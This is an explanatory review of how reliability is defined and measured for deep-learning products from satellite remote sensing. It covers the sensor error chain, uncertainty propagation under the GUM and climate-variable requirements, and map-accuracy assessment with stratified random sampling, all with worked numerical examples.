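# Reliability of Deep Learning in Satellite Remote Sensing: What Is Required and How the Surveys Define It

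## How satellite data become maps and how the models are scored

Remote sensing, or Earth observation, means measuring the Earth's surface, oceans or atmosphere from a distance, mostly with satellites. The instruments record reflected light, heat or radar echoes, and software turns those recordings into usable products, such as a map of tree cover for a forester or an outline of flooded land for a flood agency. Since about 2015, this software has increasingly used deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from examples instead of following rules that an expert wrote.

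*Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) puts the world's land area at nearly 1.5 trillion pixels if each pixel is 10 metres wide. If 1% of those pixels were mislabelled, the errors would cover about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mongolia. Reliability is how far a user can depend on a model's output, with its stated uncertainty, for a given use under the conditions in which the model will run. Errors can enter well before the data reach the model, so it helps to follow one pixel from the start.

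### One pixel, from sensor to label

Sentinel-2, for example, is a European mission that images the land in 13 bands of visible and infrared light. The European Space Agency (ESA) regularly publishes measurements of its errors. Suppose one of its pixels covers a 10-metre square of spruce forest.

A detector on the satellite turns sunlight reflected by the trees into a number, which is above zero even in darkness. In ESA's *Data Quality Report* (2024), the average dark signal is 440 to 520 counts, depending on the band, on a scale of about 4,000. Calibration removes it. Other corrections at this stage, according to a University of Twente textbook, include evening out detectors that respond differently to the same light, correcting for signal that leaks between channels, and filling in for defective detectors. Engineers also apply a gain, which they update each month by recording sunlight from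 a diffusing panel on board.

The remaining error in brightness is about 3%, within the 5% requirement. Deru, Clerc and colleagues (2025), in *Sentinel-2 MSI level-1 Radiometric Uncertainty Tool, status and application to tandem analysis*, estimated the error pixel by pixel for a vegetated scene and also found it to be under 3% in every band but one. Their tool does not yet fully account for stray light, which is not negligible within about a kilometre of bright objects.

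ESA then projects the image onto a map, using a model of terrain height to put hillsides in the right place. The catalogue entry *Sentinel-2 L1C*, from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), describes the result as overlapping tiles of 110 by 110 kilometres. The map's pixels do not line up with the detector's original footprints, so software interpolates each new value from old ones. The new pixels are 10, 20 or 60 metres wide depending on the band, according to *Processing levels*, a guide from the data centre EODC.

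Position errors remained even after ESA aligned the images to a global reference set. The 95% error in position averaged 8.6 metres for one satellite and 8.2 metres for its twin, nearly the width of the pixel. If the spruce stands beside a road, part of the reading may come from asphalt. Deru and colleagues found that position errors matter most where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

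The product at this point, Level-1C, holds top-of-atmosphere reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that returns to space. Users recover it from the stored number:

reflectance = (stored number − 1,000) ÷ scale factor

A stored value of 1,400 means a reflectance of 0.04, calculated by subtracting 1,000 and dividing by 10,000. The subtraction has been needed only since 25 January 2022, when ESA began adding 1,000 to the stored numbers so that very dark surfaces could have slightly negative reflectances. If a network were trained on stored numbers from 2021 and run on stored numbers from 2023, its inputs would be 1,000 higher for the same forest unless someone converted the numbers to reflectance first. On the day it introduced the offset, ESA also corrected a 1.1% difference in brightness between the two satellites.

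Some of the light the satellite measures never touched the forest, because air and haze scatter sunlight into the telescope. Gases also absorb part of the light that the trees reflect. Atmospheric correction estimates and removes these effects to give the reflectance at the ground, the Level-2A product in ESA's *Products and Algorithms*. For dark surfaces this is probably the weakest step before the model. ESA requires the error to stay below 5% of the reflectance plus 0.005, which comes to 0.007 for spruce that reflects 4% of red light. In ESA's *Sentinel 2 L2A Data Quality Report* (2022), every band missed this target, though the measurements came from an older version of the software.

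The same difficulty occurs with other programs and satellites. CEOS's *ACIX III Land Results* compares correction programs on 90 scenes from the EnMAP and PRISMA satellites and reports an average uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on wavelength and sensor. That average may overstate the uncertainty for dark forest in red light, but an error of 0.02 there would be half of the signal.

Software also flags clouds in a mask, which sometimes misses cloud and sometimes discards clear ground. ESA (2024) tracks how often each error occurs. When the mask misses thin cirrus, the model receives the cloudy pixels as if they were forest.

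Finally, the network takes in the pixel's corrected values, usually with those of its neighbours and sometimes with those from other dates. Training has already adjusted the network's weights so that its outputs match the reference data (labels or field measurements) as closely as possible, so errors in the reference data affect the weights. *Artificial intelligence to advance Earth observation* (Tuia, Schindler and colleagues, 2023) describes several common faults in reference data. The data may not line up with the image in position or scale, or may refer to things that no satellite can record, such as the legal boundary of a land parcel. They often consist of scattered points, with nothing known about the ground in between.

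### Tasks and scores

Most models in the field do scene classification, semantic segmentation or regression. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) distinguishes scene classification, which gives one label to a whole image patch, from semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. Regression estimates a quantity. For example, *Deep Learning and Earth Observation to Support the Sustainable Development Goals* (Persello, Wegner and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that maps vegetation height across whole countries from stacks of Sentinel-2 images.

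| Task | Usual score | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying a scene | Overall accuracy: correct answers ÷ all answers | 950 of 1,000 patches correct gives 95% |
| Labelling each pixel | Intersection over union (IoU): pixels that model and reference both assign to a class ÷ pixels that either assigns to it | 80 flood pixels in common, 20 false and 20 missed gives 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67 |
| Estimating a quantity | Root mean square error (RMSE): square root of the average squared error | Plots of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 m, estimated at 13, 17, 20, 23 and 27 m, give 2.3 m |
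| Estimating a quantity | R-squared: 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared deviations from the mean) | The same five plots give 1 − 26/250 = 0.90 |

Each score can make a model look better than it is. If 950 of the 1,000 patches are forest, a program that labels everything forest also reaches 95%. Uneven classes are normal in this field. Indian Pines, a widely used test image of farmland, has 1,428 samples of one corn class and 20 of oats, as Huang and Hu point out. IoU is a better measure for rare classes. If the flood in the table lies in an image of 10,000 pixels, only 40 pixels are wrong and the accuracy is 99.6%, but the IoU is still 0.67.

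R-squared depends on how much tree height varies across the test plots. If the same five errors occurred in a plantation with trees 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres tall, R-squared would drop to 1 − 26/10, or −1.6, although the RMSE would not change. The RMSE is a single average, so it does not show that the model in the table overestimates short trees and underestimates tall ones. This can matter because Tuia and colleagues single out very tall vegetation as one of the rare cases that may be important.

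All four scores measure a model's performance only on the test data, and its performance may differ in a region that contributed no training data.

### Uncertainty, shift and the variety of satellite data

Some errors persist however many examples a network trains on, because the data are noisy or lack the necessary information. This is called data uncertainty. For example, a 10-metre pixel that is half wheat and half road does not show where one ends and the other begins. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a city and a forest with the same temperature, which no number of temperature readings can distinguish. A different measurement might distinguish them, so data uncertainty, usually called "irreducible", is irreducible only for a given set of inputs.

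Model uncertainty comes from having too few training examples of some kind of landscape, from an unsuitable network design, or from chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks, which can disagree about individual pixels. More or better training data reduces this uncertainty. It should be high for an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, such as a mangrove swamp for a network trained on Scandinavian forest.

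A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of plants, which look very different after rain and after a drought. The January 2022 offset produces a shift without any change on the ground.

Shifts are more common in satellite data than in ordinary photographs, which nearly always have three colour channels and a natural "up". Rolf and colleagues compare two optical sensors at the extremes of pixel size, WorldView-3 at 0.3 metres wide and MODIS at 500 metres. One MODIS pixel covers as much ground as nearly 2.8 million WorldView-3 pixels. Images from Sentinel-1, a two-channel radar, have almost nothing in common with Sentinel-2's thirteen optical bands. Even with a single sensor, haze, sun angle and season change how a field looks within weeks, and farms and cities look different from one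 region to the next.

Labels add further variety. A person usually labels a photograph by looking at it, but labels for satellite data often come from another source, such as a field visit or, as Gawlikowski and colleagues note, an image with much finer resolution than the one the network will use. A correct label can therefore describe something that the coarser image cannot show. Field labels also have a place and a date, so a researcher must choose which satellite image to pair with them. A field that a surveyor marked as maize in July can be bare soil in an image from April. Rolf and colleagues write that even the large public datasets sample populated areas of the Global North more densely than the rest of the world.

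### How deep learning arrived, and what the reviews made of it

Persello and colleagues cite studies from 1990 that applied neural networks to satellite images. The networks then became unpopular for a long time. Interest revived when a network called AlexNet won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled, ordinary photographs. Remote sensing researchers followed a few years later. The reference list of *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning in Remote Sensing* (2017) includes a 2015 conference paper that compared hand-designed features with convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, and a 2016 paper that reused networks trained on ImageNet.

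Zhu, Tuia and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning in Remote Sensing*, counted papers on the subject from 2014 onwards, found exponential growth and wrote that deep learning was "taking off". They judged that deep networks tended to beat methods built on hand-crafted features, but acknowledged that some colleagues wanted to resist a "black box". Their open questions included whether networks would transfer well enough to extract information for the whole globe, and how to work with so few labels. They hardly discussed uncertainty, apart from remarking that satellite data are measurements of controlled quality and so allow estimates with confidence attached.

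Four years later, Persello and colleagues listed uncertainty first among the open challenges. They credited deep learning with state-of-the-art performance across many tasks, but argued that people would not trust the models without some indication of how reliable each prediction was. They also called limited transfer one of the greatest challenges. They wrote that a model trained to map slums in Dar es Salaam would probably fail in Bangalore or São Paulo because the images, the cities and even the definition of a slum differ.

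In a 2024 journal review, Tuia and colleagues thought that classical tasks such as land-cover classification were fairly mature, but that the methods still needed substantial work to be truly useful to society. They listed adapting models to new places with little data as a research direction. They discussed uncertainty less, mostly as something researchers should report honestly and as a property that automated model design might improve. These reviews are good evidence of what specialists worried about at the time, but they do not measure how large either problem is.

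Researchers who define reliability in this field do so in four ways. Measurement scientists, including satellite calibration teams such as Deru and colleagues, ask for a documented uncertainty on every value. Map-accuracy statisticians, including Stephen Stehman, Giles Foody and Pontus Olofsson, whose work Rolf and colleagues cite, judge a finished map against a random sample of reference points. Machine-learning researchers such as Gawlikowski and colleagues judge a network by whether its confidence scores match how often it is right. Writers on trustworthy AI, such as Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues in *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (2024), treat reliability as one requirement alongside security, explanation, privacy and fairness.

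## The measurement view: every value needs a traceable uncertainty

Metrologists, who study measurement, regard a satellite product as a measurement and hold that a measurement can't be interpreted without its uncertainty. Suppose one map puts a forest's biomass, the dry weight of its trees, at 250 tonnes per hectare, and another puts it at 290. If each value has a standard uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 10 tonnes and the errors are independent, the gap of 40 tonnes has an uncertainty of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 tonnes. The maps disagree, because the gap is almost three times its uncertainty. If each value had an uncertainty of 30 tonnes, the gap's uncertainty would be about 42 tonnes, and a gap of 40 would be unremarkable.

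Climate modellers also need the uncertainty when they correct a running model with observations, a procedure called data assimilation, because they give more weight to whichever source is less uncertain. If a model forecasts a soil moisture of 0.20 ± 0.04 and a satellite product gives 0.30 ± 0.02, the satellite gets 80% of the weight and the corrected value is 0.28. If the product's real uncertainty is 0.08, it should get only 20% of the weight, and the corrected value should be 0.22. Understating the uncertainty therefore moves the model too far towards the less reliable value.

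Uncertainty also carries over from one product to the next. Yoshida, Spady and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Essential Climate Variables*, examine how uncertainty in sea surface temperature affects the monitoring products derived from it. Povey, Bulgin and Gruber (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Utilising Uncertainty Information*, warn that incomplete uncertainty information easily leads to mistakes in significance tests.

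### The measurement guide, traceability and QA4EO

The common standard is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS, 2022), which maintains the list of essential climate variables (ECVs), adopted the guide's definition for its requirements. It defines uncertainty as describing "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand", where the measurand is the quantity to be measured. Error is the difference between the result and the true value, which nobody knows exactly. A result can be correct by chance and still have a large uncertainty.

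Under the GUM, a scientist first writes the result as a function of its inputs. Each input then gets a standard uncertainty, either from the scatter of repeated readings or from other evidence, such as a calibration certificate. The propagation rule combines them:

u(result)² = sum over inputs of (sensitivity × u(input))² + terms for errors that the inputs share

The sensitivity to an input is the derivative of the function with respect to that input, or how much the result changes per unit change in the input. Scientists often double the combined uncertainty to get an interval that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, if the errors follow a normal distribution.

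A result is traceable if a documented chain of calibrations links it to a reference, normally a unit of the International System of Units (SI), and every link has a stated uncertainty. A forester's tape might trace back through a steel rule in a calibration laboratory to the definition of the metre. The chain for a satellite instrument also starts in a laboratory, but the instrument can't be brought back for recalibration after launch. CEOS's *The Importance of Data Quality in Enabling Interoperability* recommends checking Level-1 products against reference measurements after launch. It also recommends that every product include its measurand and its uncertainty relative to a reference, ideally one traceable to the SI.

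These ideas reached satellite agencies through the Quality Assurance Framework for Earth Observation (QA4EO). According to ESA's *Quality Assurance*, CEOS established QA4EO after the Group on Earth Observations, an intergovernmental partnership, called for a harmonised strategy that would let users assess data "at face value". The framework has ten guidelines, and ESA stresses that following them should not be bureaucratic or costly. In a report on a QA4EO workshop, Greening states the central principle that all data and derived products must carry "a fully traceable indicator of their quality".

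CEOS's *Quality Indicator* defines a quality indicator as anything from an uncertainty budget, which lists each source of uncertainty and its contribution, to a simple flag. *End to End ECV Uncertainty Budget* (Santoro and Cartus, 2025) is the seventh version of such a budget for ESA's biomass project. A biomass map with only a "good" or "poor" flag on each pixel might also satisfy QA4EO, but a climate modeller could not compute weights from the flags.

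### The rule applied to one tree

Foresters rarely weigh a tree. They estimate its biomass from its size, using an equation that researchers fitted to trees of known biomass. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?*, built a simulated benchmark on the most widely used equation for tropical trees:

biomass = 0.0673 × (density × diameter² × height)^0.976

Biomass is in kilograms, wood density in grams per cubic centimetre, trunk diameter in centimetres and height in metres. For a tree with a wood density of 0.65, a diameter of 30 cm and a height of 20 m, the bracketed term is 0.65 × 30² × 20 = 11,700, which gives a biomass of about 629 kg.

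Now suppose that the diameter and the height each have a standard uncertainty of 10%. In an equation made of powers, the exponent multiplies the relative uncertainty. Height has an exponent of 0.976, so it contributes 9.8%. Diameter is squared inside the bracket, so its exponent is 2 × 0.976 = 1.952 and it contributes 19.5%. If the two errors are independent:

√(19.5² + 9.8²) = 21.8%, or about 137 kg

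Diameter accounts for 80% of the variance (the squared uncertainty). Measuring the height perfectly would only reduce the total uncertainty to 19.5%, whereas halving the diameter's uncertainty would reduce it to 13.8%. This is a problem for satellite estimates, because satellites can measure canopy height much more directly than trunk diameter.

The 22% leaves out several sources of uncertainty. Including a 10% uncertainty in wood density would raise it to 24%. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the equation oversimplifies and rests on limited data. Errors shared by all the trees matter even more when many trees are added up. For 100 trees like this one, independent errors largely cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 2% in the total. But if the tape reads 10% too long, every tree comes out about 20% too heavy, and so does the total.

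A trained network breaks this chain because its function was learned from noisy examples. Software can compute the network's derivatives, so an engineer can still pass the uncertainty of the diameter through it. However, a tree recorded as 30 cm wide might really have been 27 or 33 cm wide, and the network learns from the mixture of all the trees with that record. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the reference uncertainty for a network from the pooled training data, not from the error of one tree. A network also has no exponent to inspect, and its weights do not show how far the learned function is from the true one, especially for a kind of tree that was missing from the training data.

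### The numbers that climate users ask for

GCOS gives its requirements at three levels. The threshold is the minimum for data to be useful, the breakthrough would bring a significant improvement, and the goal is the level beyond which no further improvement is necessary. The uncertainties below are two standard deviations. The biomass figures come from GCOS's *Above-ground Biomass* and the others from the 2022 requirements. GCOS (2025) lists an updated edition of the 2022 requirements.

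| Quantity | Goal | Breakthrough | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above-ground biomass | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Aerosol optical depth (how strongly haze dims light) | 4% or 0.02 | 10% or 0.03 | 20% or 0.06 |
| Chemical composition of aerosol particles | 20% | 40% | 60% |

GCOS also limits the drift of any bias over time, because a slow drift looks like a climate trend. For biomass the limits are 5%, 10% and 20% per decade. The list currently covers 55 variables. GCOS aims to finalise a revised set by 2028, according to its *Call for Review of Essential Climate Variable*.

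The single tree's uncertainty is 22% at one standard deviation and so 44% at two, which would not meet the biomass threshold. The comparison is a little unfair because the requirement applies to map cells, most of which hold many trees.

Space missions set their own accuracy requirements. The Global Ecosystem Dynamics Investigation (GEDI), a NASA laser instrument on the International Space Station, measures forest structure. Wang and colleagues report that 80% of its biomass estimates must have an error below 20 tonnes per hectare (Mg/ha) or below 20%. The two limits are equal at a biomass of 100 tonnes per hectare. If an estimate needs to meet only one of them, the error can reach 40% for a sparse forest of 50 tonnes per hectare, and 60 tonnes per hectare for a dense forest of 300 tonnes per hectare.

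If errors are normally distributed, 80% of estimates lie within 1.28 standard deviations, so the 20% limit implies a standard deviation of about 16%. This is close to the GCOS threshold of 15% for one standard deviation. But the GEDI rule puts no limit on the worst fifth of the estimates, which may come from unusual forests.

### From raw signal to climate variable

*Uncertainties of Satellite-based Essential Climate Variables from Deep Learning* (Gou, Salberg and colleagues, 2024) surveys how well deep learning fits into this tradition. The abstract of the journal version, *Uncertainty Quantification of Satellite-Based Essential Climate Variables Derived from Deep Learning* (Gou, Salberg and colleagues, January 2026), puts more emphasis on the uncertainty of the inputs.

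The survey traces uncertainty through the processing levels, from the raw signal (Level-0) to finished gridded products (Level-3 and Level-4). Raw data contain sensor noise and the variability of the real world. Calibration adds model uncertainty because calibration models are imperfect. When a physical quantity is then retrieved from the calibrated data, all of this becomes data uncertainty in the input, and the retrieval model adds its own errors. Model uncertainty at one level thus becomes data uncertainty at the next. Deep learning is usually applied from Level-2 onwards, when the input already contains errors from the earlier steps.

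The survey's longest example is GRACE, a pair of satellites that measured changes in the Earth's gravity, and its successor GRACE-FO. Gravity changes as water moves, which alters the distance between the satellites, and the instruments track the rate of this change to better than a micrometre per second. Analysts use onboard accelerometers to remove the effects of air drag and sunlight. They then subtract models of the tides, atmosphere and ocean, and later a model of land that is still rising after the ice age. This chain contains no neural network, but the sensor noise and the errors of the background models are poorly known, so formal propagation does not give realistic uncertainties for the gravity fields. Gou and colleagues consider propagation all the way to the products that climate users want "currently not feasible".

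Gou and colleagues argue that users should care about the total uncertainty more than about its split into data and model uncertainty. For a set of networks that could all have come from the same training data, the total is:

total variance = average of the variances that the networks state + variance of their predictions

The first term is data uncertainty and the second is model uncertainty. If three networks predict 10, 12 and 14 mm of water and each states a variance of 4, the variance between their predictions is 2.7, so the total is 6.7, a standard deviation of 2.6 mm. Errors in the training data affect both terms, so with real data nobody can separate them cleanly. The total does not depend on how it is divided between the two terms, and it is what someone using a map to make decisions needs. The map's producer has more use for the split, because a large model uncertainty suggests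 that more training data would help.

Their overview table lists an example of a deep-learning study for nearly every essential climate variable and marks those that quantify uncertainty. Only 14 have the mark:

- On land: soil moisture, terrestrial water storage, ice sheets and ice shelves, and human water use.
- In the ocean: sea ice, sea level, surface temperature, subsurface salinity, nitrous oxide, nutrients and oxygen.
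- In the atmosphere: lightning, upper-air temperature and clouds.

Four of the 14 (human water use, nitrous oxide, nutrients and oxygen) did not use satellite data. Snow, biomass, land cover and precipitation are among the variables without a mark. The table only lists examples, so a missing mark does not prove that no such study exists. For instance, the text of the same survey describes a Bayesian network for forecasting precipitation.

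### Two experiments, on snow and on stored water

Gou and colleagues then tried the methods on two variables. For snow cover, they trained ten networks of the same design on images of Norway and Sweden from 2016 and 2017, and tested them on images from 2018. The networks used five bands of SLSTR, a sensor on the Sentinel-3 satellites. The reference data were finer Sentinel-2 images in which an algorithm marked the snow and an expert checked the result. Each network estimated the share of a pixel covered by snow and the data uncertainty of that estimate. The disagreement among the ten networks gave the model uncertainty.

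On the test year, the stated total uncertainty closely matched the typical error up to 38 percentage points of snow cover. Above that, errors became smaller as the stated uncertainty grew. Uncertainty was highest near the snow line, as expected.

The team then ran the Scandinavian networks on the European Alps, without reference data to score the result. The snow on the mountains looked right by eye, but the output also showed snow north of the Alps and classified some clouds as snow. Most of these errors had a high uncertainty. For clouds, the model uncertainty was often the larger part, which fits the lack of cloudy images in the training data. But in cloudier images, the interior of thick clouds often came out as 100% snow with an uncertainty near zero. This is the worst outcome for the measurement view, since a climate model would give those pixels almost full weight.

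The second experiment estimated monthly changes in the water stored in 189 river basins. The change in storage equals precipitation minus evaporation minus runoff, so the inputs were the values of these three quantities over 11 months, 33 numbers in total. Gou and colleagues averaged 11 datasets each for precipitation and runoff and 14 for evaporation, and used the spread among the datasets as the input uncertainty. The target storage changes came from GRACE. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2010 (18,144 samples) and tested it on data from 2011 to 2013 (6,804 samples).

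They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty with networks of the same basic design, and added a classical least-squares fit. The methods differed mainly in the source of the spread in their predictions. The Bayesian network used probability distributions in place of fixed weights, the dropout network switched off units at random, and the ensemble combined networks trained from different starting points. The fourth method was an ensemble that also ran each network many times on inputs varied at random within their uncertainty. The table shows the share of test errors within one, two and three stated standard deviations.

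| Method | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected for normal errors | 68% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Bayesian network | 67.7% | 93.1% | 98.8% |
| Dropout | 72.1% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Ensemble | 67.3% | 93.0% | 98.6% |
| Ensemble with sampled inputs | 66.7% | 91.2% | 97.6% |
| Least squares | 61.7% | 88.1% | 95.9% |

Least squares, the closest of the five methods to the GUM, did worst. It propagates input uncertainty but assumes that the equation is right, and here the equation was a simple linear one. The networks did better, but the test was mild because it covered the same basins in the three years right after training.

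Gou and colleagues favour the ensemble with sampled inputs because it gave higher uncertainties around Hudson Bay and in northern Siberia, where the runoff datasets disagree most. They consider these more realistic than the lower values from the other networks. However, the ensemble had the poorest coverage of the four networks, with about 600 of the 6,804 errors falling outside two standard deviations instead of the expected 340 or so. The input uncertainties may be part of the reason. Datasets that share a source can share its errors, so agreement among them is not a calibration.

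### Traceable inputs, untraceable function

One objection to the measurement view is that traceable inputs do not make a traceable output. Suppose an engineer draws a thousand diameters around 30 cm and a thousand heights around 20 m for a tree, and runs a biomass network on each pair. The spread of the results fairly represents the measurement error. But if the network underestimates this species by 100 kg, all thousand results are about 100 kg too low, and the spread does not reveal it. Training several networks helps when they disagree, but networks that learned from the same incomplete data can agree on a wrong answer, as they seem to have done over thick cloud.

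Metrologists could reply that an instrument can be a black box and still be traceable. A laboratory can calibrate a thermometer without a theory of how it works, by comparing it with a better one across a stated range. In principle the same should work for a network, but the range is harder to state because landscapes, seasons and clouds have no simple scale like 0 to 100 °C. The comparison also needs reference data with a known uncertainty. Gou and colleagues trained on snow maps that had no traceability chain, and they call the lack of ground truth a major barrier to checking uncertainties for climate variables.

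Scientists should keep a physical model wherever they have one, but the GUM rule for propagating uncertainty can fail even then. *Quantifying Uncertainty Bounds in Spectral Shallow Water Bathymetry* (Ghannami, Sicot and colleagues, 2026) studied estimates of water depth from the colour of shallow water, using a physical model of how light travels through it. The study used simulations, so the true depth was known. The rule gave reliable bounds for clear water and a hyperspectral sensor, which typically records 100 to 300 narrow bands. It performed worse in complex water or with a multispectral sensor, which usually has fewer than a dozen bands. The rule treats the model as a straight line around the estimate, and that approximation can break down with so few data per pixel. A method that tracks how the fit worsens as the assumed depth changes was more robust.

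Some recent work combines the two approaches. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (Zheng, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a case study that pairs a simulator of the satellite observations with machine-learning modules to infer the hidden physical quantity and its uncertainty. This keeps the physics in the inference, but any error in the simulator carries over to the result. AlphaGalileo's *Fast AI for satellite learns to quantify uncertainty* reports that a Shanghai Jiao Tong University team published a probabilistic method in December 2025 for retrieving gases, mainly carbon dioxide, from satellite data. The method aims to keep the speed of machine learning while supplying the uncertainties that data assimilation needs.

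Reporting uncertainty is becoming normal practice outside deep learning. In *Confidently Uncertain*, Verhoelst, Povey and colleagues (2026) write that most observing systems for essential climate variables now produce uncertainties as part of the retrieval, a task producers once left to later validation. Their paper is about how to validate those uncertainties. Validation matters even more for a neural network, because nobody can derive its uncertainty from a known equation. It requires independent measurements from the places where people will use the map.

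## The map-accuracy view: reliability is shown by a random sample of reference points

Map-accuracy statisticians judge a map's reliability by checking it at a random sample of reference points in the mapped area, using an independent and more accurate source. The method is the same whether a neural network, a simpler algorithm or a person made the map, and it does not require the model's equations, weights or confidence scores.

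Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025), in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, set out the current rules for CEOS. They call a map without an accuracy assessment "an untested hypothesis" that nobody should use as a source of information. They also reject the common machine-learning practice of scoring a network on held-out training data and reporting the score as the map's accuracy. The score helps a developer choose between models, but the held-out labels usually share the faults of the training labels and seldom come from a random sample of the mapped area.

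### Which samples count

In a probability sample, chance decides which places the analyst checks. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) requires that the analyst know the probability of selection for every place in the sample, and that every place in the region have some chance of selection. Points taken only along convenient roads, or only from the middle of large, uniform fields, do not meet these conditions. If clouds hide part of the region in the reference imagery, that part has no chance of selection, and the map's producer should report how large it is.

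Random selection lets a statistician calculate how far off the result could be by chance, without assuming anything about the landscape or the model. The estimate is unbiased even if neighbouring points resemble each other. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore see no general need for a gap between training areas and reference points, whereas advocates of spatial cross-validation keep whole blocks of territory out of training.

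The reference label must be better than the map's label. It can come from a field visit, from finer imagery, or from people who carefully interpret the imagery used to make the map. These interpreters should not know what the map shows at each point.

### A map of cleared forest, step by step

Suppose a map of 100,000 hectares shows 2,000 hectares of cleared forest. A simple random sample of 600 points would put only about 12 in the mapped clearings, too few to judge how accurately they are mapped. The analyst therefore stratifies, drawing 100 random points from the mapped clearings and 500 from the other 98,000 hectares. Interpreters find that 85 of the 100 points and 5 of the 500 are on cleared land.

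A point in the mapped clearings stands for 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 hectares, and a point elsewhere stands for 98,000 ÷ 500 = 196 hectares. Multiplying the points by these areas gives the error matrix, a table that compares the map's labels with the reference labels:

| | Cleared in the reference data | Not cleared in the reference data | Total on the map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mapped as cleared | 85 points, 1,700 ha | 15 points, 300 ha | 2,000 ha |
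| Mapped as not cleared | 5 points, 980 ha | 495 points, 97,020 ha | 98,000 ha |
| Estimated total | 2,680 ha | 97,320 ha | 100,000 ha |

Three accuracy figures follow from the matrix:

- Overall accuracy is the correctly mapped share of the whole area: (1,700 + 97,020) ÷ 100,000 = 98.7%.
- User's accuracy is the share of the mapped clearings that are real: 1,700 ÷ 2,000 = 85%. Machine-learning researchers call it precision.
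- Producer's accuracy is the share of the real clearings that appear on the map: 1,700 ÷ 2,680 = 63%. Machine-learning researchers call it recall.

Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because a map with no clearings would score 97.3%. Converting points to hectares also matters, because the raw points would give a producer's accuracy of 85 ÷ 90, or 94%, and an estimate that 15% of the region is cleared.

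Counting the map's pixels gives 2,000 hectares of clearings. Subtracting the 300 hectares of false clearings and adding the 980 hectares of missed ones gives 2,680. The pixel count is right only if the false and missed areas are equal. For a rare class they often aren't, because the rest of the map is so large. Here, a 1% error rate over 98,000 hectares affects a larger area than a 15% error rate over 2,000 hectares.

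Counting pixels to estimate change is riskier still. If two yearly forest maps each mislabel 5% of pixels, and the errors are independent, comparing the maps will show change in about 9.5% of pixels even if nothing changed on the ground.

The estimate of 2,680 hectares has its own uncertainty, because another random draw would have given different points. Olofsson and colleagues calculate the standard error from each stratum's share of the map (W), the share of its points on cleared land (p) and its number of points (n):

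standard error = total area × √(sum over strata of W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1))

The mapped clearings contribute 0.02² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 99, or about 0.0000005, to the variance. The rest of the map contributes 0.98² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 499, or about 0.0000191. The square root of their sum is the standard error, 0.0044, which is 442 hectares out of 100,000. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±870 hectares, so the cleared area is probably between 1,810 and 3,550 hectares.

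The map's 2,000 hectares falls inside that interval, so the pixel count could be right. But the true area could also be more than 3,000 hectares, which nobody could learn from the count alone. The estimate of producer's accuracy is also imprecise, at 63% plus or minus 20 percentage points.

About 97% of the variance comes from the part of the map outside the mapped clearings, where the estimate depends on five points. More points in the mapped clearings would barely help. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend a separate stratum where missed clearings are likely, citing *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020). Suppose all the missed clearings lie in a belt of 8,000 hectares along existing clearings. If the analyst moved 250 of the 500 points into that belt, the interval would shrink to about ±350 hectares without any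 additional points. The risk is that a single point landing on a missed clearing outside the belt would then add 360 hectares to the estimate.

### Where the 85% target came from

Many people in remote sensing have treated 85% as accurate enough for a map. The figure goes back to the US Geological Survey (USGS), where Anderson, Hardy and colleagues (1976) listed ten criteria for a national scheme in *A Land Use and Land Cover Classification System*. The first was that people interpreting the images should identify categories with at least 85% accuracy. Anderson and colleagues considered 85 to 90% satisfactory for planning and management, but regulation and tax assessment would usually need more, at much higher cost. They added that ground surveys were no better, since the 1969 Census of Agriculture had missed 14% of farms.

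So the target was set for a particular purpose, which concerned human interpreters. The clearing map easily meets the target on overall accuracy, only just meets it on user's accuracy and misses it on producer's accuracy. The pass on user's accuracy is doubtful, because 85 correct points out of 100 give a confidence interval from 78% to 92%.

Foody (2008), in *Harshness in image classification accuracy assessment*, objected that the 85% target can be inappropriate and that the usual assessment is biased against the map. He pointed out that people often use maps from other fields without question, although those maps might score poorly under the same test.

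Tyukavina and colleagues also decline to name a universal threshold. A team that sends police to stop illegal logging needs few false alarms and can tolerate some missed clearings, while an analyst who wants strata for a sample needs few missed clearings and can tolerate some false alarms.

Penn State's *Case Study* describes how random pixels from the USGS's 1992 national land cover map were checked against aerial photographs. The estimated chance that a pixel was correct was only 38 to 62%. The USGS advised people to merge pixels into larger blocks, or to merge the 21 classes into nine. That advice was more useful than simply declaring that the map had failed. A threshold makes sense when a particular user sets it for a particular measure and says how certain the result must be.

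### One figure for a region, nothing for a pixel

An overall accuracy of 98.7% is of little use to a climate modeller who wants an uncertainty for every pixel. Errors also cluster in certain areas. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison of global surface water maps in which every map had an overall accuracy between 98% and 100%, but between 74% and 89% in the error-prone zone, mostly shorelines and river banks.

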